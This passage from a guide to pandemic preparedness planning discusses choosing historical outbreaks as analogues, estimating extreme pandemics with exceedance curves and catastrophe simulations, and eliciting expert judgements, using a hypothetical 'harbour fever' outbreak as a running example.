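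Counting near-pandemics can improve an estimate of pandemic risk when there have been few full pandemics. By the end of 2018, there had been no known coronavirus pandemics, or one if a coronavirus caused the 1889 pandemic. But SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous 16 years, each with a far higher fatality ratio than influenza. The epidemiologist Jimmy Whitworth told the Hallett inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. A planner could have seen that only by counting the near-pandemics.

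### Which features carry over

Borrowing from past outbreaks works better for some features than others, as the four influenza pandemics in Britain show. Estimates for these pandemics come from the *SPI-M Modelling Summary* (2018), which the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling wrote to advise the government.

| | 1918 | 1957 | 1968 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who fell ill | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% | 5–10% |
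| Case fatality ratio | About 2% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.2–0.4% | About 0.01% |
| Waves | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the three larger pandemics, the share of people who fell ill stayed between a quarter and about a third. The fatality ratio varied 200-fold across the four, so if a planner borrows severity from one of them, the result depends mostly on which one they pick. The group warned against using the 2009 pandemic to predict how severe the next one will be.

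The wave pattern of a past outbreak is hard to reuse in a scenario because it depends on what people were doing at the time. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, Britain's first wave peaked as schools broke up for the summer, and infections climbed again when they reopened in September. A scenario that copied those two waves would partly reflect the school calendar. The same virus can also produce different waves in different countries. In the 1968 influenza pandemic, Britain had a small wave followed by a large one the next winter, which was unusual worldwide.

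To model how fast a national epidemic would spread, the group built a weekly profile similar to London's second wave in 1918, with about 22% of all cases in each of the two peak weeks. If half the population falls ill, about 11% of people do so in each peak week, which matches the 10–12% that officials used in planning. This estimate of the worst week therefore rests on one wave in one city. The harbour fever stress test used a similar peak, with a fifth of patients arriving in the busiest week, and the hospitals would look better prepared if the real epidemic were flatter.

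The feature of 1918 that people most often borrow is its age pattern, in which influenza killed unusual numbers of young adults. In *Global Mortality of “Spanish” Influenza*, Johnson and Mueller call this pattern one of the pandemic's identifying characteristics. Steele, Tilstra and colleagues, in *Age-specific mortality patterns across influenza pandemics* (2026), checked whether later pandemics shared it. Using deaths from all causes in up to 48 populations, they calculated each age group's excess death rate by subtracting the rate predicted from the previous ten years' trend from the actual rate. In all 13 populations with usable data for 1918, excess death rates peaked at ages 25 to 39. No population had that pattern in 1957, 1968 or 2009, when excess deaths between the ages of 5 and 64 were typically close to zero.

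Deaths among people aged 5 to 24 rose sharply in percentage terms in 1957, but the absolute increase was small because so few people of that age normally die. Steele and colleagues counted only the first year in which each country recorded cases, so they would miss deaths in later waves, and most of the populations they studied were in rich countries. Despite these limits, the result is strong enough that planners should treat the young-adult peak as a possibility to test, not as a normal feature of pandemic influenza.

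### Moving 1918 to the present

Murray, Lopez and colleagues' *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006) is the best-known attempt to estimate how many people a virus like that of 1918 would kill today. They calculated how many more people than expected had died during the 1918 pandemic in places with good death records. Their data covered 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006). The share of the population that died varied 31-fold, from 0.25% in Wisconsin to 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar.

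Murray's team then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others, to relate each place's death rate to its income per head and latitude. Latitude had no significant effect, so they left it out of the projection. Income explained about half of the variation. A place with 10% more income had a death rate 9–10% lower, so a place with twice the income had roughly half the death rate. They applied this relationship to 2004 incomes and populations and projected 62 million deaths (range 51–81 million), 96% of them in the developing world.

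The range covers only the uncertainty about a repeat of 1918. It doesn't account for the next virus being milder or worse, so the toll could exceed 81 million. Murray and colleagues called their result a plausible upper bound, but they also accepted that the next pandemic could be more severe than 1918.

The estimates for rich countries are the least certain, because by 2004 these countries were far richer than any had been in 1918 and the equation had to extrapolate well beyond its data. According to CIDRAP News, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, wrote in a commentary that the method cut deaths in the developed world to a third of their 1918 level, which he thought "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". The method gave 297,000 deaths for the United States, while the US government's estimate for a similar pandemic was 1.9 million, more than six times as many.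 A hospital planner would need to know which of these assumptions lay behind a figure before using it.

The equation has no term for antibiotics, intensive care or age. Influenza often makes patients vulnerable to bacterial pneumonia, which doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics to treat, so the projection probably overstates deaths wherever patients could get those drugs. Intensive care would also save some people, but only while beds were available. Before COVID-19, British officials planned for a worst case in which 328,000 patients would need critical care. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota doubted that rich countries could maintain even ordinary medical care, because they depend on drugs made abroad and have little spare hospital capacity. "We'll be lucky to have 1918 medical care," he said. Ferguson also noted that 35 million people were living with HIV at the time of his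 comments, a danger that did not exist in 1918.

An older population could raise or lower the number of deaths, depending on which ages the disease kills most. Suppose harbour fever makes 4 million people ill, with the same risk of illness at every age. In a young population like that of 1918, 70% of people are under 40, 25% are between 40 and 64, and 5% are older. In a modern population, the shares are 47%, 33% and 20%. If the disease kills 2.5% of patients under 40 and 1% of everyone else, it causes 82,000 deaths in the young population and 68,000 in the modern one. If it instead kills 0.1% of patients under 40, 0.5% of those between 40 and 64, and 5% of older patients, deaths rise from 18,000 in the young population to 48,000 in the modern one. A planner needs the fatality ratio for each age group to see either change, because the 1918 average doesn't show how the risk of death varied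 with age.

### A procedure for choosing analogues

It is easy to pick an outbreak because it gives the answer someone already expects. A few rules make that harder.

1. Write down the quantity the scenario needs and the decision that depends on it. The best analogue for the length of a hospital stay may be a poor one for speed.
2. List the candidates, and the rule for including them, before working out what each would imply. "Every respiratory outbreak since 1889 that reached several countries" is a rule that someone else can check.
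3. Score similarity feature by feature. SARS and COVID-19 come from closely related viruses, but COVID-19 spread widely among people without symptoms and SARS did not, so a single score for overall likeness would mislead anyone planning to isolate patients.
4. Use several analogues and run the scenario separately with each one. Taking midpoints from the British table, the four influenza pandemics have an average fatality ratio of 0.6%. Without 1918, the average is 0.15%. The first figure describes none of the four.
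5. Record every adjustment, with the original value, the new value and the reason.

The last rule catches mistakes. In their moderate scenario, Department of Health and Social Care officials assumed that 32.5% of the population would fall ill, the midpoint of the 1957 and 1968 estimates, and that 0.2% of those patients would die. That comes to about 43,000 deaths, but they wrote 65,600, which is exactly 0.2% of the people who fall ill in their worst case. They seem to have carried over the wrong total.

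Planners should also widen the range of any number they borrow from an analogue. For new wildlife diseases, *A Framework for Modeling Emerging Diseases to Inform Management* (Russell, Katz and colleagues, 2017) recommends including the uncertainty in the original disease's estimate, then adding more depending on how closely the two diseases are related, judged by genetic distance, origin or the environments in which they occur. If the average hospital stay for the analogue was estimated at 8 to 10 days, a planner might use 5 to 15 for harbour fever. The size of the extra margin is a judgement, but leaving it out means assuming that both diseases have the same average stay.

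The rules can be applied to the question of whether doctors could stop harbour fever by isolating patients. The record since 1889 contains nine respiratory outbreaks. Infection without symptoms was widespread in six of them and probably in the 1889 pandemic as well. SARS was the clear exception, and doctors at first saw little symptomless infection in MERS. Seven of the nine outbreaks therefore suggest that isolating patients would not be enough. But the comparison is unfair because harbour fever has only 60 known patients.

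### Missing outbreaks and famous ones

Most of those nine outbreaks are on the list because they became pandemics, partly because they spread silently. Outbreaks that infected a few dozen people and died out rarely left a record. If history books described ten small clusters and five had become pandemics, a new cluster would seem to have a 50% chance of becoming one. If another 90 had died out unrecorded, the true share would be 5%. The officials watching harbour fever's first 60 patients should therefore expect a better chance of containing it than they would infer from the list. This bias matters less in planning for Disease X, because the scenario assumes that containment failed.

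Mild pandemics are also missing from the older record. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, total deaths in Britain did not clearly rise, and between 6,000 and 32,000 people in Mexico had caught the virus before scientists identified it. Without laboratories, doctors in 1850 might have taken the same event for a bad influenza season. If so, the older record makes pandemics look rarer and deadlier than they were. Department of Health and Social Care officials thought it highly unlikely that a pandemic worse than their worst case had gone unrecorded, because it would have been so large.

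Well-remembered outbreaks have too much influence. Murray called the 1918 pandemic "the benchmark against which we worry about future flu pandemics" in Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*. Steele and colleagues suspect that the memory of 1918 led doctors and researchers to look for deaths among the young in later pandemics and to exaggerate them. In *Down memory lane*, Staub and Floris describe how interest in 1918 surged among scientists and the public during COVID-19. Smaller outbreaks can also have too much influence, as when British planners used SARS as their only model for a new disease.

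COVID-19 is the most recent and vivid analogue, and anyone writing a scenario for Disease X has lived through it. They could easily assume that a vaccine will arrive within a year, or that children will be mostly safe, without noticing that these assumptions come from COVID-19. Planners can check for this by removing each analogue in turn and seeing whether the plan changes. If removing COVID-19 halves or doubles the planned number of children's hospital beds, that number depends on one outbreak, and the planners can decide whether they intended that.

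## Estimating events worse than any on record

Counting past outbreaks gives a frequency of zero for any event larger than the worst on record, which is a poor estimate for worst-case planning. Statisticians get a better estimate by fitting a curve to the sizes of past epidemics and extending it past the largest. Modellers can also simulate thousands of hypothetical pandemics. Both methods produce an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that an event will exceed a given size.

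### Exceedance curves and heavy tails

An exceedance probability is the chance that an event of at least a given size will begin in any one year. An exceedance curve plots this chance for every size. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, estimate a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people and a 0.6% yearly chance of one that kills at least 100 million.

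Planners often call an event with a 1% annual probability a "1-in-100-year" event, because its return period, the inverse of that probability, is 100 years. Such events need not occur a century apart. If the chance is 1% every year, any given century has a 63% chance of at least one and a 26% chance of two or more. An annual chance of 4.2% amounts to a 35% chance of at least one event over a decade.

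Epidemic sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but account for much of the total harm. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) lists 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The four largest epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV) caused about 82% of all the deaths, and leaving out the Black Death alone would cut the average to 3 million. A short record will probably miss the epidemics that cause the most harm.

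### The generalised Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with record-breaking events. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes. An analyst picks a threshold, sets aside every event below it and fits a curve only to those above. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the sizes above it approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Among events larger than the threshold u, the share that also exceeds some larger size x is

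(1 + ξ × (x − u) / β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter β stretches the curve to fit the data. The tail parameter ξ controls how quickly the chances shrink as events get larger. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. If ξ is zero, the chances shrink exponentially and enormous events are practically impossible. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law, where every tenfold rise in size divides the chance by 10^α. Here α = 1/ξ is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Once ξ reaches 1, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of the data tends to keep climbing as events are added.

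If events killing at least 0.1% of humanity, about 8 million people, have a 1% chance each year, a simple power law gives the chance of any larger event.

| Share of humanity killed | Yearly chance if the exponent is 0.5 | Yearly chance if the exponent is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least 1% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| At least 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Over a century, the chance of an event that kills at least 1% of humanity is 27% with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% with an exponent of 1. Both curves start from the same point and would fit the same run of moderate pandemics, so a planner could not easily tell from experience which one is right.

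The method adds little for events no worse than those on record. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* fitted a related curve to weekly US death rates from pneumonia and influenza for 1979 to 2011.

They estimated the yearly chance of exceeding the highest rate in those years at 3%. A simple count gives the same answer, since one year in 33 is also 3%. The curve becomes useful for rates well above that one, because there are no recorded cases to count.

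### Two studies of past epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a list of epidemics since 1600 and analysed the 395 that occurred before the end of 1945. They excluded later epidemics because vaccines and treatments cut many of them short, and they wanted to measure what diseases do without such interventions. They had death tolls and durations for 182 epidemics. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 they had only dates and signs that the toll was small.

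The team measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 pandemic had the highest on the list, at 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics above a very low threshold, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today, and found a tail parameter of 1.40, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.71. Randomly changing every intensity by up to 50% made little difference. The fitted values imply that about one epidemic in 280 reaches the intensity of 1918.

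The yearly chance also depends on how many epidemics begin each year, which varied ninefold over the period. Marani's team kept the curve of sizes fixed and let this number vary. If a share P of epidemics stays below some intensity and n epidemics begin in a year, the chance that all of them stay below it is P^n. The team averaged this chance over 20-year windows. They estimated that the return period of an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 was 91 years at the time and is 400 years today, a difference due entirely to the change in the number of epidemics.

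Those figures are wrong. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), quoted in Likelier's *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?*, explains that the code added up the epidemics of two consecutive years and treated them as one year's. If that doubled the number of epidemics, the return periods should be about twice as long, or roughly 800 years today for a pandemic as intense as 1918's. The team's best-known figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic as intense as an unchecked COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, falls to about 21% by the same rough adjustment. The mistake affects the estimated rate at which epidemics begin but not the tail parameter.

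Cirillo and Taleb worked from the total deaths in epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people and found a tail parameter of 1.62, equivalent to an exponent of 0.62.

A tail parameter above 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a finite population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale mathematically so that the upper limit of 7.7 billion deaths moved to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical list. They call the higher figure a "shadow mean" because it includes disasters that are possible under the curve but have not yet happened. They estimated how large epidemics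 become once they start but not how often they start, so the study gives no yearly probabilities.

The two tail parameters, 1.40 and 1.62, differ by less than the standard error of 0.52 Cirillo and Taleb report. Both are above 1, so neither fitted curve has a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that past averages are a poor guide, and Marani's team concludes that extreme epidemics are relatively likely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics began in the years Marani's team covered, and the two lists probably share many death counts.

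In the worked example, an exponent of 0.71 gives an 18% chance per century of an event that kills at least 1% of humanity, and an exponent of 0.62 gives a 21% chance. But Cirillo and Taleb's standard error implies a 95% range for the exponent of about 0.4 to 1.7, which gives chances per century from 34% down to 2%.

### Old death counts, scaling and changing rates

The physicist Álvaro Corral refitted the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He notes that the list contains only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and he found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Chinese records are also sparser for earlier periods. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* draws on 5,338 Chinese records of epidemics, of which only 247 predate the Ming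 dynasty, and warns that better record-keeping may explain part of the later rise.

Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by changing each death toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics at random. The tail parameter stayed above 1 every time. Corral answers that deleting events does not correct for events that nobody recorded. A 20% margin is also narrow, since Cirillo and Taleb's table lists anywhere from 25 to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian. The epidemics missing from old records are mostly the smaller ones, so the tail probably looks heavier than it is.

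Cirillo and Taleb scale past epidemics to today's population and calculate that the Black Death would now kill 2.7 billion people and the Plague of Athens 13 million. Corral asks why the deaths in Athens should be divided by the population of the world when the population of Greece would make more sense, and why deaths should rise in proportion to population at all. His refit suggests that scaling hardly affects the exponent (0.35 with it, 0.34 without). Scaling matters much more to a planner who uses a single scaled epidemic as a scenario, because the figure of 13 million is based on the assumption that a plague in one city-state would have reached the same share of people everywhere.

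Marani's team dropped the assumption that epidemics occur at a constant rate because it is the easiest to criticise. Under that assumption, they had calculated a return period of 235 years for the 1918 influenza pandemic in every period. They still assumed that epidemic sizes followed the same curve in 1650 and 2020. Corral doubts that medieval and modern epidemics are comparable, since they spread differently and health services can now do more to contain them. Marani's curve is therefore best read as an estimate of the danger from a disease that medicine cannot yet treat, as would probably be the case for Disease X in its first months.

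Corral also disputes the shape of the curve. He fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and it matched the data as well as a power law did. The log-normal also has a heavy tail, but the probability of extreme death tolls eventually falls faster than under a power law. A true power law's exponent should stay steady as the threshold changes, but the one he fitted rose from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds.

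The choice of curve makes fairly little difference to most plans. In the worked example, Corral's log-normal values and Cirillo and Taleb's exponent both give a yearly chance of 0.24% for an event that kills at least 1% of humanity. For an event that kills at least 10%, they give 0.04% and 0.06% respectively. The uncertainty in the exponent is far larger than the difference between the two methods. The choice of curve matters a great deal for averages, though. Corral asked how many people a pandemic would finally kill if it had already killed a million. The 18 past epidemics that reached a million deaths averaged 21 million, the log-normal gave 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gave an infinite average.

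In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated its return period at under 12,000 years. The most intense epidemic in the data used to fit that curve killed about 2% of humanity. An estimate so far beyond the data depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and the 2023 correction would also change it.

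### Simulating pandemics that never happened

Insurers had a similar problem with hurricanes and earthquakes, because few places have a long enough record of the worst ones. They turned to modellers who understand how storms and faults behave and can simulate many possible years. Madhav and colleagues applied this approach to disease for a World Bank volume on pandemic preparedness, using a model from the biotechnology company Ginkgo. They covered respiratory pandemics and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and worked in four steps:

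1. They drew the starting dates of outbreaks from past frequencies. On average, their influenza pandemics arrive about 30 years apart, and a coronavirus like the one that caused SARS emerges about every nine years.
2. They drew the properties of each outbreak at random from ranges in the literature, including R0, the fatality ratio, the country of origin and the delay before governments respond. Where evidence was thin, they relied on expert judgement.
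3. They simulated the spread day by day through thousands of local populations linked by flights and commuting, with countermeasures and vaccines arriving later.
4. They repeated this for 100,000 versions of "next year" and ranked the years by deaths. The 1,000th worst year marks the 1-in-100 level.

Small differences in the inputs can lead to very different pandemics. Sharma and colleagues' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* gives two examples. One virus has an R0 of 1.68 and a fatality ratio of 1.7%. Countermeasures bring its reproduction number down to 0.99, and it kills 12 million people. The other has an R0 of 1.72 and a fatality ratio of 4.5%. Countermeasures bring its reproduction number down to 1.05, and it kills 83 million.

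The respiratory simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year, but almost no simulated year comes close to that average. About half of the simulated outbreaks kill around 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million cause 68% of all deaths.

| Return period | Yearly chance | Deaths worldwide | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1,400 | Almost none |
| 20 years | 5% | 5.6 million | 0.07% |
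| 35 years | 2.9% | 22 million | 0.28% |
| 50 years | 2% | 35 million | 0.45% |
| 100 years | 1% | 68 million | 0.86% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 110 million | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 220 million | 2.8% |

Between 8 million and 80 million deaths, the simulated yearly chance falls from 4.5% to 0.8%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.75, close to the 0.71 that Marani fitted to historical data. At higher death tolls, the simulated chance falls much faster than Marani's. Going from 110 to 220 million deaths cuts it fivefold, while Marani's exponent would cut it by a factor of only 1.6. The difference probably comes from the simulation's inputs. Once a virus has infected most of the people it can reach, deaths can rise further only if it kills a larger share of them, and the modellers drew influenza's fatality ratio from a distribution with an exponent of about 2.2. A different assumption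 about fatality would have changed the simulated chance of the largest death tolls.

The two approaches also disagree about frequency. The 1918 pandemic killed about 1.7% of humanity if the toll was 32 million, the figure Marani's team used. On the simulated curve, an event of that size has a yearly chance of about 0.4%, roughly three times what Marani's method gives after the adjustment for the coding error. (The comparison is loose, because Marani's team measured deaths per year and the simulations count total deaths.)

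Other estimates are closer to the simulations' results. Madhav and colleagues estimate an 18–26% chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 over the next decade. Airfinity, a London forecasting company, put the chance at 27.5% by 2033 (Fortune, 2023). Estimates of the average annual death toll have risen. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, expected about 720,000 deaths a year from pandemic influenza, while the newer simulations produced an average of 1.6 million for influenza alone. The economist Dean Jamison worked on both, so the increase reflects new methods and data more than a disagreement between rival groups.

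The simulated curve includes all direct deaths, even unreported ones, so users need to look up death tolls counted the same way. Looking up COVID-19's 6.5 million recorded deaths gives a yearly chance above 4.5%, not the 2–3% that Madhav and colleagues give for a pandemic like COVID-19.

The confidence intervals are misleadingly narrow. The range at the 1-in-100 level, 58 to 80 million deaths, reflects only sampling variation within the catalogue and, as the modellers acknowledge, leaves out the chance that the inputs are wrong. They also checked the model against the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the simulated peaks fell within a few weeks of the real ones in most countries. That is a fair test of how the model simulates global spread, but a mild pandemic can't show whether its estimates for the most extreme events are right.

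For Disease X, the most serious gap is that the modellers excluded diseases carried by mosquitoes, bacterial diseases, laboratory accidents and any pathogen unknown to science. They point out that HIV would once have belonged in that last group. Because of these exclusions, they call their estimates a lower bound. A planner who uses the curve for Disease X is assuming that it will behave like a new influenza virus or coronavirus.

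### The insurers' 1-in-200 shock

European insurers already have to plan for one point on such a curve. EU rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For a sudden jump in deaths, the *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module*, published in 2024 by the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, represents this as a rise in death rates of 0.15 percentage points for 12 months. In the harbour fever country of 10 million, that would be 15,000 extra deaths if everyone had life insurance.

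Madhav and colleagues' 1-in-200 event kills 1.5% of humanity, ten times the 0.15% death rate in the insurance shock. On their curve, a death rate of 0.15% has a return period of only 20 to 35 years. Part of the gap could be because insurers' customers tend to be richer and healthier than average, and because a pandemic can last longer than the 12 months the shock covers. Living in a rich region explains only some of the gap, since the simulated age-adjusted death rate around the North Atlantic is still half the world's. The insurance shock comes from a standard formula for the solvency of companies, and a health ministry that used it as a 1-in-200 pandemic could badly underprepare.

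### Picking one severity level

To read a severity from the curve, a planner has to decide how rare an event to plan for. Engineers often design bridges for winds with a 2% yearly chance and build the most critical levees for floods with a 0.1% chance, because a levee failure can flood a city. Madhav and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that every country could prepare for a respiratory epidemic with a 5% yearly chance. On their curve, such an epidemic causes 5.6 million deaths worldwide. That is about half of the 11 to 12 million deaths they attribute directly to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, so a country that met this standard would not be ready for a repeat of that pandemic.

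The choice of return period matters most when the periods are short. Moving from a 1-in-10-year to a 1-in-20-year event raises the estimated death toll from 1,400 to 5.6 million, whereas moving from a 1-in-100-year to a 1-in-200-year event raises it by about 60%. The choice between 1-in-20 and 1-in-50 also matters much more than the choice between 1-in-100 and 1-in-200.

Cost can help officials decide how severe a worst case to plan for. The harbour fever worst case has 40,000 deaths among 10 million people, or 0.4%, which makes it about a 1-in-45-year event if the country's risk matches the world average. A 1-in-100-year event would have 86,000 deaths. The extra beds and staff needed to prepare for it would be useful only in a pandemic worse than the current worst case, which has roughly a 2% chance of happening each year and a one-in-three chance over 20 years. Officials can weigh that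 chance against the cost of the beds and staff, and against what else the money could buy.

Planners should then test the plan against death tolls above and below the one they chose, because the estimates differ so much. If the estimated yearly chances are wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true 1-in-100-year event could kill from about 20 million to 150 million people worldwide. For death tolls above about 1% of humanity, where the fitted and simulated curves diverge, the return period is too uncertain to justify the choice of scenario on its own. In that range, planners would do better to find the death toll at which the plan fails and ask whether it is plausible.

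The scenario should include the level, the curve it came from and how deaths were counted for that curve. The level sets only the total number of deaths. The 86,000 deaths could come from 4 million patients with a fatality ratio of about 2%, or from 1 million with a ratio of almost 9%. Hospitals would need very different numbers of beds in the two cases, and the curve gives no basis for choosing between them.

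## Eliciting judgements from experts

Specialists may have views on questions that an exceedance curve does not answer, such as how severe each case would be. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect those views as numbers, along with each specialist's uncertainty about them. Governments often consult experts more loosely, for example by asking them to challenge figures that officials have drafted. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a systematic review of such methods, found that forceful or senior people can dominate panels that meet in person, and that researchers often do not explain how they combined several opinions into one figure.

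Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say elicitation is best suited to things that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They add that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. The death toll of Disease X is partly such an outcome, because it depends on what governments and frightened people do. The length of a hospital stay depends much less on their behaviour.

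In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a task force on health decisions (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) also warns that experts may have seen too little to narrow the range of plausible values for some quantities, such as infection rates for a new virus. It still favours asking experts when a better grasp of the uncertainty would probably change a decision. For harbour fever, whether hospital beds run out depends mostly on severity, so the share of ill people who need hospital care is worth asking about.

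### Running an elicitation

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) began with the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* how to run it with a coordinator, a facilitator, an analyst and a "problem owner", who for harbour fever would be the health ministry. Preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and getting answers to 20 or 30 questions from one group takes another two to six weeks. That is a long time in a growing epidemic, so planners have good reason to do most of the work beforehand.

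Hemming and colleagues aim for a panel of 10 to 20 experts, though they cite evidence that groups gain little beyond 6 to 12. Age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will give good estimates, so they mainly look for people who can understand the questions, and then for variety. A Disease X panel made up of influenza specialists would probably describe something like influenza, so a planner would want an intensive care doctor, a mosquito specialist and someone who has worked in outbreaks abroad. Reports should state the panel's mix of expertise. Of the 13 pathogen rankings that Pulik and colleagues reviewed, five did not state the participants' expertise, so readers cannot tell which specialties dominated those panels.

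At a first meeting, the facilitator explains the purpose, goes through the questions and warns the experts about common errors. People tend to stay too close to the first number they see (anchoring), and they judge an event likely if they can easily remember a similar one (availability). Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers will soon be known, such as ones about the weather. They also hold back background data until after the first round to prevent anchoring. A briefing pack full of COVID-19 figures would pull estimates for Disease X strongly towards COVID-19.

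**Wording the questions.** "How severe will Disease X be?" has no answer that anyone could check. A better question is "Of every 1,000 people who develop symptoms in this country during the first six months of the next pandemic caused by a virus unknown today, how many will spend at least one night in hospital?" This version specifies the place, the period and the way of counting. Asking about people out of 1,000 also causes less confusion than asking for a percentage. Two specialists from outside the panel should check the draft questions.

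To estimate a quantity, each expert works alone and gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Experts give the extremes first so that they think about them before settling on a best guess.

Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst converts every range to the same one. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's confidence and S the standard level, the new limits are

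B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose a doctor answers the hospital question with a lowest value of 10, a highest of 60 and a best guess of 20, and is 75% confident that the true value lies in that range. Rescaling to a standard 90% confidence level widens the range to 8 to 68 per 1,000. This method is crude, and experts can change the new range in the second round if they think it misrepresents them. Asking everyone for a 90% range would be simpler, but Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level.

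**Discussing and answering again.** The facilitator shows everyone's ranges under code names and asks what could make the figure very high or very low. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then answers again in private. In one example from the guide, a panel estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, everyone said 0.5 or less except one person, whose much higher answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

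That single case was chosen to illustrate the method, but Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested it more widely in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They found that pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and that discussion improved both.

The final report should give each expert's second-round answers alongside the pooled answer and list the assumptions, and it should go back to the panel for approval. A planner who sees only the pooled answer can't tell whether the experts agreed or split into two groups.

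### Four protocols

IDEA borrows from two older methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and see summaries of the group's answers between rounds, but never talk to each other. In risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer test questions, and their scores determine how much weight their other answers get. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies much more on conversation. The comparison below draws on the one by Soares and colleagues.

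| | Contact between experts | How the group reaches one answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Delphi | None, only summaries between rounds | Repeated rounds until answers converge, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | Experts cannot question each other on complicated subjects |
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator, usually in person | Agreement on what a rational, impartial observer would believe | Agreement can hide real uncertainty |
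| IDEA | One discussion between two private rounds | Average of the second-round answers | No compulsory test of the experts |
| Classical model | None needed | Average weighted by test scores | Good test questions are hard to find |

Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods where evidence is scarce, because experts can learn from each other. They also warn that consensus can make the range of estimates artificially narrow, which matters if the range will be used to decide what to research next. Planners for Disease X have little evidence and also need to set research priorities. A discussion followed by private answers, as in IDEA, seems the best compromise, since experts can share what they know without having to hide their disagreement.

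### Averaging answers that disagree

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a pandemic worse than the harbour fever worst case at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their ordinary (arithmetic) average is 3.7%, or about once in 27 years. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 1%, or once in 100 years. A ministry could justify quite different budgets from the same three answers, depending on which average it used.

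The arithmetic average makes sense if one of the experts is right and planners don't know which. It depends mostly on the highest answer. If the third expert said 20% instead of 10%, the arithmetic average would rise to 7%, while the geometric mean would rise only to about 1.3%. The geometric mean makes sense if all three experts are estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It is very sensitive to low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

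Experts on Disease X probably disagree because they have different ideas of how pandemics start, so the arithmetic average of their estimates is usually the safer choice. Planners should average the quantity they need. Suppose three experts put the chance of needing a stockpile at 0.1%, 1% and 10% a year. If the stockpile will last 20 years, their estimates imply a 2%, 18% and 88% chance of using it, which average 36%. Averaging the annual estimates first gives 3.7% a year, or 53% over 20 years. That is too high, because each year the stockpile went unused would make the third expert's estimate less credible.

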